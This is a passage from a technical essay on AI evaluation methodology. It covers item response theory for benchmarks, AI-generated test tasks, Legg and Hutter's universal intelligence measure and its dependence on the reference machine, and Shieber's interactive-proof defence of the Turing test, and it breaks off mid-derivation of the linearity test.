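How often this matters depends on how similar language models are. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that a single scale may fit models better than it fits people, because all models are first trained to predict internet text.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) provide some support in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*. They fitted a single ability score for each model, using results from 172 models on 22 datasets. Given one correct and one incorrect held-out response, the formula assigned the correct one the higher chance of success 83% of the time. Giving each model a separate ability score for every dataset raised this only to 87%. However, much of the predictive power came from knowing which questions were hard, and an average over so many responses can hide a model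 that is unusual in one area.

Hofmann and colleagues found that Amber-6.7B became less truthful during training, and its score on TruthfulQA fell. But when they put all six benchmarks on a single scale, the model's estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose, because the scale gave most weight to items that followed the general trend. So they went back to a separate scale for each benchmark. Allowing two to five abilities within a benchmark, instead of one, brought no consistent improvement.

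The order of difficulty also changes with language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated versions of the same questions and found an average rank correlation of about 0.47 between their difficulties, both for school mathematics and for MMLU. Errors in estimating the difficulties would lower this figure, so the true agreement may be higher. But a tester who calibrated questions in English could not safely use the same difficulty values in another language.

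Newer models may also differ from the ones used to calibrate the test. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on everyday questions with a hidden catch. The pairs with the most similar failures were all made up of weaker open-weight models, while Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. Li and colleagues calibrated one benchmark on models released before May 2024 and applied that calibration to 322 later ones. The average error in estimated ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126, which is tolerable, but the later models were at most a generation or so newer.

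Some ways of saving money on calibration assume that new models will resemble old ones. Huang and colleagues ran only six real models and created imaginary ones by having groups of the six vote on each answer, so no imaginary model can fail an item that all six passed.

### Items that nobody has tried

Adaptive selection works better with a larger pool of questions, because the pool is more likely to contain a suitable one. When Truong and colleagues simulated test-takers, 31 questions chosen adaptively from a pool of 5,236 safety questions were enough for 95% reliability, but 31 from a small pool were not. Across their datasets, adaptive selection needed on average 53% fewer questions than random selection. Because simulated test-takers follow the formula, these results don't show what would happen with a model that doesn't.

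A generator could keep supplying new items, but there is no record of who passes a new item. Truong and colleagues therefore trained a program to predict an item's difficulty from its text. A language model first turns the text into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the program computes a weighted sum of them. They then trained another language model to write items of a requested difficulty, rewarding it more the closer the *predicted* difficulty came to the request. Once trained, the model wrote 64 candidates for each request, and the team kept the one whose predicted difficulty was closest.

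The questions missed their target difficulty by only 0.12 to 0.15 units, but those errors were measured with the same predictor that supplied the training rewards. A question can be on target according to the predictor and still be much easier or harder than intended. Training against a fixed predictor may even favour questions that it wrongly rates as on target.

Truong and colleagues also tested 35 real models on generated safety questions. For the eight models kept out of calibration, abilities estimated from the original questions and from the generated ones had a correlation of 0.81, though with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.96. They reported a correlation of 0.96 for the calibration models, but there they compared estimates from the original questions with estimates from a set that included those questions, which makes a high correlation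 likely. In both cases they estimated the new questions' difficulties from the models' actual answers, so neither correlation tests the difficulty predictions made from the questions' text.

To place an untried item on the scale, a tester has to assume that the link between wording and difficulty still holds for that item and for the models that will take it. Truong and colleagues' formula also assumes that every item has the same discrimination. These assumptions are safest for items much like the old ones. A company that had tried 50 versions of the crate problem on several models could reasonably assume that the next version would be about as hard. It would have much less reason to trust a predicted difficulty for its first refund problem, the kind of item that would widen the test.

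Examiners avoid guessing how hard new items are by including them unscored in live tests for people. Testers of language models can do the same, and running an extra question on a model takes little compute. They still need enough different models to answer it, and the difficulty they measure can change once developers start training on that kind of problem.

### Checks for misfit and quotas for content

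Testers can check whether a system's answers fit the formula. One common measure gives each wrong answer a value of P/(1 − P) and each correct answer a value of (1 − P)/P, where P is the formula's predicted chance of a correct answer. If the formula is right, the average should be close to 1. A wrong answer on an item with a P of 98.9% has a value of 90, which is high enough to justify a second look.

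An adaptive test chooses items for which P is about one half, so both values are close to 1 whether the system answers correctly or not. The better the items match the system's ability, the less this check can detect. Li and colleagues report that their formula fits acceptably or well on all five of their benchmarks. That result describes the calibration data as a whole, and a single new model could still depart from the formula.

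The remedy is to include some items that the selection rule would reject. Suppose the formula predicts that a system will fail 1.1% of the easy items, but it really fails 10%. If the tester adds 20 random easy items, the system will fail at least two about 61% of the time. A system that fits the formula would do so only 2% of the time. Together, those 20 items carry less information about ability than one matched item, so a program that maximizes information would never choose them. Some methods covered in *Are We Testing Too Much?* instead direct extra tests towards rare failures. That approach suits the safety questions to which *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies Hofmann and colleagues' procedure, because one dangerous answer can matter more than the average.

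Content quotas can keep an adaptive test from neglecting topics. Human examinations often require a fixed number of items of each type, and the ETS researcher Martha Stocking joked that so many constraints left most adaptive tests "barely adaptive". Li and colleagues recommend quotas for language models because a shortened test may otherwise concentrate on narrow skills. But with 40 items and ten topics, each topic gets only four items, and a system that fails 30% of the items on one topic would get all four right 24% of the time. A separate ability scale for each topic would catch more of these weaknesses, but it would require more items and undo much of the reduction in test length.

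Quotas can also reveal a gap in the stock if the testers base the list of topics on the company's work before looking at the items. If the quota is four refund problems and the stock has none, somebody has to write them.

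## Can an AI system that invents tasks remove the fixed design?

Chollet suggested in 2019 that a program could write the problems a test is missing, provided it kept learning. This "teacher" program would set tasks for "student" programs and use their results to look for new tasks that were challenging but still solvable. The tasks would change as the students improved, so no fixed program would determine in advance what the test could contain.

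### A teacher that learns

Chollet compared his proposal to POET, a system that researchers at Uber published the same year. POET makes obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It randomly alters existing courses and keeps a new one only if the current walkers find it neither too easy nor too hard. It also tries walkers on each other's courses, because a skill learned on one course may be needed on another. But its designers had limited courses to gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. POET could widen the gaps as the walkers improved, but it could not add a new kind of obstacle, such as a door.

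A program that learns is still a program, so the earlier limit on complexity applies to the whole loop. Suppose a teacher T and students S run with no outside input except a random seed s. The task x that comes i-th in the run then satisfies

K(x) ≤ |T| + |S| + |s| + |i| + c.

The students' results help the teacher choose tasks, but they add no information from outside the loop. This is why Chollet also wanted an outside source.

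A language model contains a great deal of outside material because it has trained on an enormous amount of human writing. The limit set by a generator's size was already loose for a megabyte of code, and a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, is 200,000 times as large. The model's instructions, its tendencies and the testers' methods of checking its work restrict the tasks it invents far more than its size does.

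### Choosing the settings

The smallest job testers can give an AI author is to adjust a generator that people have written. Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Benchmark Design*, describe a system called BeTaL that does this. One of their generators puts particles on a square board, moves and turns them, and asks where they end up. Its settings include the size of the board, whether the board itself can turn, and how many moves of each kind to make. The tester picks a target, such as a 50% score for OpenAI's o4-mini, and the system repeats four steps:

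1. A designer model reads a description of the settings and proposes values.
2. The generator makes a small set of problems with those values and computes the answers.
3. The target model attempts the problems.
4. The designer model gets the score and uses it to propose new values.

After ten rounds, the system keeps the values that came closest to the target. In experiments with three kinds of problem and three designer models, o4-mini's score on a larger new test was on average 5 to 13 points from the target, compared with 8 to 21 points for a partly random search. Each experiment ran only three times, so some of the designer models' advantage may be due to chance. On the board problems, the partly random search missed by 8.4 points and the designer models by 5.0 to 7.4, but the margins of error were larger than these differences.

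BeTaL can keep a test at a useful difficulty as models improve, but people have already defined every problem it can produce. In this respect it resembles adaptive selection more than Chollet's teacher.

Dsouza and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.1 to invent the settings for a test in which a model acts as an airline's customer-service agent. It suggested varying how cooperative the customer is and whether he states his preferences openly. New settings like these can narrow a coverage gap, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. However, people decided which suggestions were feasible and programmed them by hand. The experiment measured only how well the designer models could control difficulty, and they generally did this better with the settings people had written. With GPT-5 as the designer, the error in difficulty on the easier tests reached 24.4 points with Claude's settings and 15.6 with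 the human ones.

### Writing the rules

An AI author has more freedom if it writes the rules of the tasks. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, used this approach to build gg-bench:

1. OpenAI's o1 writes 1,000 rule books for two-player games, all from the same instructions.
2. It then writes a program to run each game and a description of the possible moves.
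3. Automatic checks discard games that crash, go on too long or have too many possible moves.
4. For each game, a separate program learns to play by competing against earlier versions of itself. The team saves four versions and keeps the game only if one of them beats another more than 80% of the time.
5. Language models play 30 matches of each game against the loser of that pair.

Only 126 of the 1,000 games survived. Ordinary language models won 7% to 10% of their matches, while reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, won 31% to 36%. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current systems would do.

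The fourth step is meant to ensure that a better player can win, but it is a weak check. Each pair of versions apparently played six matches, and a game passed if one version in any pair won at least five. Two equally good players would get this result 22% of the time. With six pairs, a game of pure luck would pass about three times in four, if the pairs were independent. But at most about 15% of the games can be pure luck, because a language model would win about half its matches in such a game and LLaMA-3.3-70B won only 7.4% on average.

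Some of the games also closely resemble older ones, although the instructions ruled out anything similar to Go, Nim, tic-tac-toe or chess. In Light Out Duel, players take turns switching off one light or two adjacent lights in a row of seven, and whoever switches off the last light wins. These are the rules of Kayles, a skittles game that the English puzzle-writer Henry Dudeney published in 1908. In Reach 27, players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a total, and whoever reaches exactly 27 wins. It is a relative of Nim, and the first player can always win by making the total 7, then 17, then 27. A model may know these strategies from its training data. Verma and colleagues checked the games' code for similarity only against the other games in the set, so the check couldn't detect copies of older games.

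The instructions also required every game to be quick, easy to program and free of draws. The automatic checks then narrowed the collection further. Combat games fell from 31% of the original collection to 9% of the final one, while games about numbers rose from 20% to 37%, probably because number games are easier to program correctly.

Verma and colleagues suggest that if models master these games, testers can rerun the procedure with a stronger model writing them. They have some evidence that this helps. When the weaker GPT-4o wrote the games, only 10 of 1,000 survived, and eight of those were nearly identical to tic-tac-toe. The coding instructions included a tic-tac-toe program as an example, so GPT-4o may have succeeded mainly where it could adapt that program. A stronger model might write better games, but under the same instructions they would still be short two-player contests.

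### Choosing the subject

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) let the model that writes each task choose its topic as well. They call this model the "scientist" and the model it tests the "subject", and one model can play both roles. The scientist reads a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new one as a short program, with instructions and a scoring rule. It tries the task on the subject and adjusts the difficulty. It then compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and keeps it only if it judges it "interestingly new".

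In 5,000 attempts, GPT-4o produced 1,330 tasks for itself, from Sudoku to interpreting legal texts, at about ten cents each. Some revealed surprisingly simple failures. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize them and replace "dog" with "cat", GPT-4o did the first two but did not replace "dog".

Even after 5,000 attempts, about a fifth of the proposed tasks still counted as new, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that there was more to discover. But GPT-4o decided what counted as new. Repeated runs also ended with similar collections, which suggests that GPT-4o tends to generate the same kinds of tasks. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the scientist and GPT-4o remained the subject, Claude wrote 2,873 tasks, many of them more unusual, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Claude may have produced more tasks partly because it judged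 novelty more leniently, but that wouldn't explain the difference in subject matter.

Another way to reduce dependence on the author's habits is to take ideas from an outside source of the kind Chollet wanted. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) do this in *AI GameStore* by starting with games that people already enjoy. They sampled 7,500 games from Apple's App Store and the gaming platform Steam, then kept popular, highly rated ones that a language model classified as suitable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each. People played these versions and asked for corrections, averaging nearly five rounds per game.

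The result was 100 games, which 106 people and seven AI models played for two minutes at a time. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median, but this figure depends heavily on how scores are averaged. Ying and colleagues set the median human score on each game to 100, raised any score below 1 to 1, and took the geometric mean, which gives great weight to very low scores. A model that scored 30 on sixty games and 1 on the other forty would have an ordinary average of 18.4 but a geometric mean of 7.7. The real results roughly followed this pattern, as the models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games and mostly reached 10% to 30% of the human level on the rest. The models also had to plan their moves a second at a time, while people could react continuously.

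App stores keep supplying new ideas, but a game can enter the test only if it makes sense within a few minutes, produces a numerical score, works with a keyboard and requires little specialist knowledge, which excludes poker. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only casual digital games so far.

| System | What the AI author decides | What people settled beforehand | What determines the score |
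|---|---|---|---|
| BeTaL | values of the settings | the generator and usually its settings, the target difficulty | answers that a program computes |
| gg-bench | the rules and code of each game | the instructions, the automatic checks | the game's rules and a trained opponent |
| Automated capability discovery | subjects, tasks, scoring rules | the prompts, a single written reply | a program, or GPT-4o as judge |
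| AI GameStore | the code of each adapted game | the stores, the suitability rules, the time limit | the game's score, relative to people's |

### Checking answers that the author couldn't find

An AI system that writes both the tasks and the answer key can still test abilities beyond its own. For example, o1 wrote all the games in gg-bench but lost most of its matches. It didn't have to know the best moves, since the rules determine who has won. Similarly, in BeTaL's board problems, a program can carry out the moves and compute where the particles are. Planted answers and specialized solving software can also supply answers that the AI system couldn't work out.

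These methods restrict the test to tasks that a program can check. For other questions, testers often rely on a language model to write the answer or mark the responses. Human reviewers for Lu and colleagues considered 92% of GPT-4o's tasks clear and valid. GPT-4o's marking mostly agreed with theirs (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement) but was slightly too lenient. Agreement was lower on tasks that the reviewers rated very difficult, where they may have made more mistakes too. Marking is therefore least reliable on the hard tasks that testers need for stronger models. Some tasks, such as the echolocation language, may not have a definite right answer.

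*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models write exam questions. The models wrote the questions directly instead of adjusting a generator. Dsouza and colleagues describe an earlier system, BenchMaker, as doing the same. Six models wrote questions on computer science, mathematics, medicine and understanding other people's thoughts, and ten models answered them. Automatic checks and a judging model rejected between 3.5% (GPT-5 mini) and 14.1% (Qwen3-Next) of each model's questions. Models with more rejected questions also tended to write questions that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones, even after the rejected questions were removed. Some tests may therefore seem difficult because their questions are ambiguous or wrong.

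Models' skill at answering questions correlated only moderately with their skill at writing them (rank correlation 0.37), and too few models did both for a precise estimate. Human reviewers disagreed on which questions were bad. Two people each checked 146 questions, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in five, but they agreed on only one of those five.

### What the author and the test-taker both miss

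Suppose the company asks a language model to write its accounting test, and neither this model nor the one taking the test understands partial refunds on discounted invoices. The first model may never write a problem about them, which leaves a gap in coverage. If it does write one, it may put the wrong answer in the key, and the second model may get full marks for making the same mistake. A third model checking the test would approve the problem if it had the same misunderstanding.

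Zheng and colleagues tested for a related effect, whether models do better on questions written by a model from the same company's family. The results show little sign that they do. On one set of computer-science questions, GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on questions written by a GPT model than on the others, but Claude scored 9.1 points lower on questions written by Claude. Some of this reflects difficulty, since across all the models tested, Claude's questions were about three points harder than the others and GPT's were one or two points easier.

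However, this comparison includes only questions that somebody wrote, so it can't detect a subject that every author neglects. It could also miss an error that all the models share, because their answers would all match the wrong answer in the key.

Lu and colleagues recommend using several models to write tasks. How much this helps depends on whether the models omit different things. If three models each have a 30% chance of omitting a kind of problem, and their omissions are independent, all three will omit it only 2.7% of the time. If they all omit it because it is rare in their training text, the figure could be close to 30%. The differences between GPT-4o's tasks and Claude's suggest that models from different companies are at least partly independent. But models can also share an omission because they have the same instructions. In BenchBench, all of them worked from summaries of the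 same four existing benchmarks, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that any gaps in those benchmarks carry over.

Human reviewers can help find subjects missing from the questions, but only if they have something to compare the questions with, such as the company's files or a list of errors that customers have reported. A clerk looking through last month's invoices would probably find a partial refund within minutes. She could then give it to the author model, which could write a hundred variations on a case it would not have produced on its own.

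## Would a generator of all computable tasks settle the matter?

Every source of items so far leaves something out, but in theory one generator could produce every computable task. It runs its random seed as a computer program, and that program generates the task. Every computable task has a seed because some program generates it. The generator can stay short and fixed because the seed supplies the rules of each task.

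### A score over every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) used this idea to define intelligence for any agent, human or machine. They started from the view that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An *environment* is anything that responds to each of an agent's actions with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one, but an agent that notices a bias can do better. An ordinary test item is also an environment, with the question as the observation, the answer as the action and the mark as the reward.

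They give an agent a the score

U(a) = Σ 2^(−K(m)) × V(a, m),

where the sum runs over every computable environment m. V(a, m) is the total reward the agent can expect in m, which the definition limits to 1. K(m) is again Kolmogorov complexity, here the length of the environment's shortest program. Since a program's length depends on the language, the definition also needs a *reference machine*, one general-purpose computer on which all the programs run.

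The factor 2^(−K(m)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit in the environment's program halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Any generator with infinitely many items must weight some more than others. Legg and Hutter favoured short programs because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but gives 58 next. An examiner marking an IQ test would count 58 as wrong only because its rule is more complicated.

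IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, would get a very low score because it could only play chess, which has a small weight. The top score would go to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier and that no computer can run. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights them by the same formula, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

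No computer can calculate the score either. To show that an environment's shortest program has 500 bits, someone would have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify them all. Other methods fail too. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could compute the complexity of any string. A slightly longer program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That string would then have a program of little more than 10,000 bits, which contradicts its complexity.

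### Versions that people can run

Researchers have built tests on the same principle, but the workable versions don't include every computable task. The earliest was the C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague published in 1998. Test-takers complete sequences of letters. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g because it interleaves two simpler sequences, and it has a complexity of 12. The formula for complexity also counts a program's running time, which makes the complexity computable.

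Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, report that working out the complexity of one 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running more than two trillion others. They also consider the test incomplete because the test-taker only predicts and never has to explore.

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed an interactive *anytime test* that adapts to the test-taker's level. The examiner can stop it at any moment and get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. They also gave complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter did.

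Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. They drew random bits until the bits formed a complete program. A particular program of L bits is drawn with probability 2^(−L), so short programs get more weight and the tester can simply average the rewards. Their reference machine was a tiny programming language with eight symbols. They added a ninth to produce random output. They discarded programs that ran too long, never read input or never wrote output. They ran each remaining program twice, the second time with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acted at random would average zero.

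In most of the tests, an agent faced 10,000 sampled programs. When each environment lasted 100,000 turns, the six types of agent finished in the order the researchers expected, with one that acted at random last and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, first. MC-AIXI's win is weaker evidence than the order of the other five, because the formula ranks AIXI first by definition. The order of those five also held in shorter tests. Small changes to the language, such as allowing 20 symbols on its tape instead of five, did not change the results qualitatively.

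Almost 40% of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer. The researchers found that programs with fewer than five symbols made dull environments, and they could not understand many of those with 30. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. The cutoff depends on the reference machine, but on any machine some finite set of environments must have nearly all the weight, as with the generator of sums of any length.

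### Twenty people against a simple program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version of the 2010 test, without its adaptive part, to 20 people from a university department. They gave the same test to Q-learning, a standard program that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. The player moves among three to nine squares. Two characters called Good and Evil also move, repeating a fixed pattern. Good leaves rewards on the squares it visits and Evil leaves penalties, but the player has to work out which is which. Each test had seven rounds, with 350 moves in all.

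On a scale from −1 to 1, the people averaged 0.237 and the program 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published figures are compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.05 in the people's favour or 0.09 in the program's. Both tended to do worse on more complex patterns, so the complexity measure captured some of the difficulty.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was probably not general enough, rather than that Q-learning was as intelligent as people. Some of their simplifications had helped the program. For example, they tried 400 combinations of its settings on similar environments and kept the best. But they suspected the main problem was the weighting of environments, which favours very simple patterns and leaves little room for rich interaction. They wanted more weight on environments that involve other agents or build on earlier knowledge.

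Legg and Veness instead suspected that the environments' simple random structure suited algorithms better than people. The full definition requires generating environments with a general-purpose language. The experiment didn't do this, so it can't settle whether they were right, and it is only weak evidence against the definition.

The environments also came from a class that excludes traps, meaning situations in which the agent gets the same rewards or penalties forever, whatever it does next. This makes scores easier to compare, but it also removes every task in which a single mistake can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a company's accounts.

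### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking of agents can depend on the reference machine. Any general-purpose machine can imitate another, given a translation program. If the translators in both directions take at most c bits, an environment's complexity can differ by at most c between the two machines. That difference is small relative to the length of a long program, but it can multiply the environment's weight by as much as 2^c, which is about a million when c = 20.

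A small example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose one environment sets sums and another sets mazes. Machine 1 has built-in instructions for arithmetic, so the sums take a 2-bit program and the mazes a 4-bit one. Machine 2 has built-in instructions for drawing maps, so the sums take 4 bits and the mazes 2. One agent, the calculator, earns 0.8 on the sums and 0.4 on the mazes. Another, the navigator, earns 0.4 on the sums and 0.8 on the mazes. The two agents do equally well everywhere else, so only these two environments affect their order.

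| Reference machine | Weight of sums | Weight of mazes | Calculator | Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.225 | 0.150 |
| Machine 2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0.150 | 0.225 |

On Machine 1, for example, the calculator gets 0.8/4 + 0.4/16 = 0.225. The agents and environments are the same in both rows, and both machines can produce every computable task. Real programming languages differ in similar ways. Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling the language Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one resembling Prolog would give more weight to those that are easy to describe with logical rules.

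*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the choice of reference machine can affect scores almost as much as the scale allows. The proof takes the version of AIXI that is optimal for one reference machine and constructs an environment based on its first action. An agent that starts with that action never gets any reward again, while any other agent gets the maximum reward forever. There is a reference machine that puts 99% of the weight on this environment and spreads the other 1% over everything else. On that machine, this version of AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

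They also proved the reverse. For any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum. That machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while an agent acts exactly as the favoured one would, but stops all rewards at the first deviation.

### Giving every task the same weight

Weighting all tasks equally, so as to favour none, is impossible with infinitely many tasks, and with finitely many it can give every agent the same score. Suppose an environment shows a sequence of eight 0s and 1s, one at a time, and rewards the agent for guessing each symbol before it appears. After any opening, half of the possible sequences continue with 0 and half with 1. After 010101, an agent that spots the pattern and guesses 0 is right in half of them, and so is an agent that guesses 1. Every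 agent therefore averages four correct guesses across the 256 possible sequences.

This is a simple case of the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that all programs that search for the best solution to a problem do equally well on average over all possible problems. In *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011), Hibbard proved a similar result for a finite version of Legg and Hutter's measure. In an earlier version of that work, *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), he took the result as a reason to look for a less abstract measure.

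Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their definition, because their weights aren't equal. They are right, but this makes the weights more important. In the guessing game, the agent that spots patterns can beat the others only if sequences with patterns get more weight.

Even with complete support, therefore, the tester still has to decide how much each task should count, and a given task may never appear in a test. An environment that sets realistic invoice problems needs a fairly long program. If the shortest one took 1,000 bits, the environment's weight would be 2^(−1000), or about one in 10^301, and in practice nobody would ever draw it. The company would have to extrapolate, in Kane's sense, by assuming that an agent that does well in simple environments can also handle invoices.

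### Where the weights could come from

One reply is that the machines in these proofs are contrived, and that a natural reference machine would give sensible results. Legg and Hutter suggest requiring the machine to be simple. They expect that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. The tests by Legg and Veness give this some support, but they used only one language and minor variations of it.

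Nobody has found a good definition of "natural", however. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines can simulate each other. He imagined moving at random from machine to machine, with a move more likely when the translator between the two machines was short. He wanted to weight each machine by its share of the visits once the process settled into a stable pattern, but Leike and Hutter report that no such pattern exists.

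Another possible rule is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. This might not rule out even the trap set for AIXI. The trap is easy to describe, and all the other environments together keep 1% of the weight, so each needs only about seven extra bits. Leike and Hutter add that such a rule just replaces the choice of machine with the choice of a standard machine.

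Legg and Veness say that a very powerful agent would score well on any reference machine if it could first train on samples from that machine. For instance, after a few samples from the rigged machine, AIXI could learn to start with a different action. But they accept that the choice of machine still matters for more limited agents, which include every system anyone can build.

The weights could also come from the tasks that people face. Legg and Veness consider a reference machine that imitates the real world, so that each challenge is as likely in the test as in life. Such a machine would be much harder to build than their eight-symbol language, and its builders would also have to decide what to count. A nurse takes temperatures far more often than she recognizes a heart attack, so a test weighted by frequency would give heart attacks almost no weight. The company can settle such questions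 for its accounts because it has its files and knows what each mistake costs. People who want to measure general intelligence would have to agree on whose tasks to count and how much each one matters.

Chollet treats intelligence as always relative to a scope, meaning a range of tasks, and doesn't look for universal weights. Even human intelligence, in his view, is general only over the kinds of problem people deal with. His measure of learning efficiency therefore applies only within a stated scope, and he thinks tests of human-like intelligence should openly use a human scope. As with a published generator, critics can then see the choice of tasks and dispute it. But two fair tests with different scopes can rank the same two systems in opposite orders, as the two reference machines did with the calculator and the navigator.

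## Can an interactive questioner do what no list can?

A tester can let a judge ask whatever she likes instead of choosing tasks and weights in advance. Alan Turing proposed such a test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He thought that questions and answers could introduce "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and his examples include requests for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and a move in a chess endgame.

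Turing's judge follows no fixed procedure, so the relocation objection doesn't seem to apply to her. But she still asks only a limited number of questions, and it isn't obvious why they should support a broader conclusion than a fixed list of the same length.

### A stored reply to everything

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers have stored a sensible reply to anything a judge could say at every point in every possible one-hour conversation. The machine only looks up the replies. It would pass any one-hour test, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking.

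A machine that answers a published list of 20 questions from memory needs to store only 20 replies. If the judge can choose among ten remarks at each of 20 turns, the machine needs more than 10^20 replies. For a full hour, Block considers a rough estimate of 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly. A conceivable machine with that capacity but no intelligence would refute that view.

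### Shieber's answer

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that such a machine is conceivable, but argues that a short test could rule it out in practice. With its steps spelled out, his argument runs:

1. If a machine passes many separate conversations of at least a minute, it can very probably reply sensibly in a large share of all possible conversations of that length.
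2. To do this from stored replies, it would need a store larger than the physical universe could hold.
3. A machine that can reply sensibly in this general way, without such a store, is intelligent.
4. So a machine that passes is intelligent, apart from a tiny chance of error.

Suppose a machine's store covers 90% of all possible exchanges, and each exchange is equally likely to come up. The probability that the store covers every one of 50 independent exchanges is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

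Shieber's own version allows for mistakes, since people make them too. In his example, a machine passes if it replies sensibly in 75% of k conversations, and the judge concludes that it could do so in at least half of all possible ones. A machine that falls short of that half passes with a probability below e^(−k/16). This is about one in 500 for 100 conversations and one in 10^27 for 1,000. (For 300 he gives one in 10^10, although his formula yields only one in 140 million. Hoeffding's bound is tighter and would justify his figure.)

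For the second step, Shieber assumes that a region 10^−35 metres across can hold at most one bit. The part of the universe that could affect us has a volume below 10^79 cubic metres, so it holds fewer than 10^184 bits, which he raises to 10^200 to be safe. English carries about one bit of unpredictability per character, so there are roughly 2^n likely ways to write n characters of questions. At 670 characters, or about 140 words, the number of likely ways exceeds 10^200. A judge can say that much in under a minute. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, 800 words would be enough to exceed that number.

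In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) also accounts for the time signals need to cross an enormous store. This reduces the limit to about 27 seconds, and a stricter physical bound on storage reduces it to 18.

Real systems reach the limit much sooner. A lookup table the size of the 100-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier (1.6 trillion bits) could cover only about 40 characters, or eight words, of free questioning, even if each reply were a single bit. So someone who has a sensible hour-long conversation with a model on subjects of her own choosing can be sure that it isn't looking up every reply.

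The third step is more doubtful. Block describes a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body and types whatever that person would have typed. It needs no table of conversations, but he argues that it isn't intelligent either. Shieber claims only to have answered the objection from the lookup machine, and allows that another objection might succeed. Testers who want to know what a system can do, rather than whether it is intelligent, don't have to settle this, but they need the first step, from a few conversations to a general capacity.

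### Checking a program without an answer key

Shieber borrowed that step, as an analogy, from computer science. In an *interactive proof*, a questioner checks a claim by asking random questions and accepts a small, known chance of error. Suppose a man claims that two large networks have different structures. The questioner can check his claim even if she can't compare the networks herself. She secretly picks one at random, relabels its points and asks him which it was. If the networks differ and he can tell them apart, he is always right. If they have the same structure, he can only guess, and the chance that he gets 20 such questions right is about one in a million.

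Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld applied a similar idea to let a computer program test itself, without a separate trusted program to supply the right answers. A function f is *linear* if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every x and y. At a fixed price per bottle, for example, 31 bottles and 12 bottles together cost the same as 43. (The inputs must form a closed system, such as whole numbers that wrap round at some huge number, as hours do on a clock.) The *linearity test* picks x and y at random, gets f(x), f(y) and f(x + y) from the program, and checks that the first two add up to the third.

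Let δ be the share of inputs on which f differs from h, the nearest linear function. The test is certain to fail if f is wrong, meaning different from h, at exactly one of the three points. Each point is random, so f is wrong at x with probability δ. Any two of the points are independent, so f is wrong at both x and y with probability δ², and at both x and x + y with the same probability. The chance that it is wrong only at x is therefore at least δ − 2δ². The same holds for the other two points, so the test fails with a probability of at least

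3δ − 6δ².

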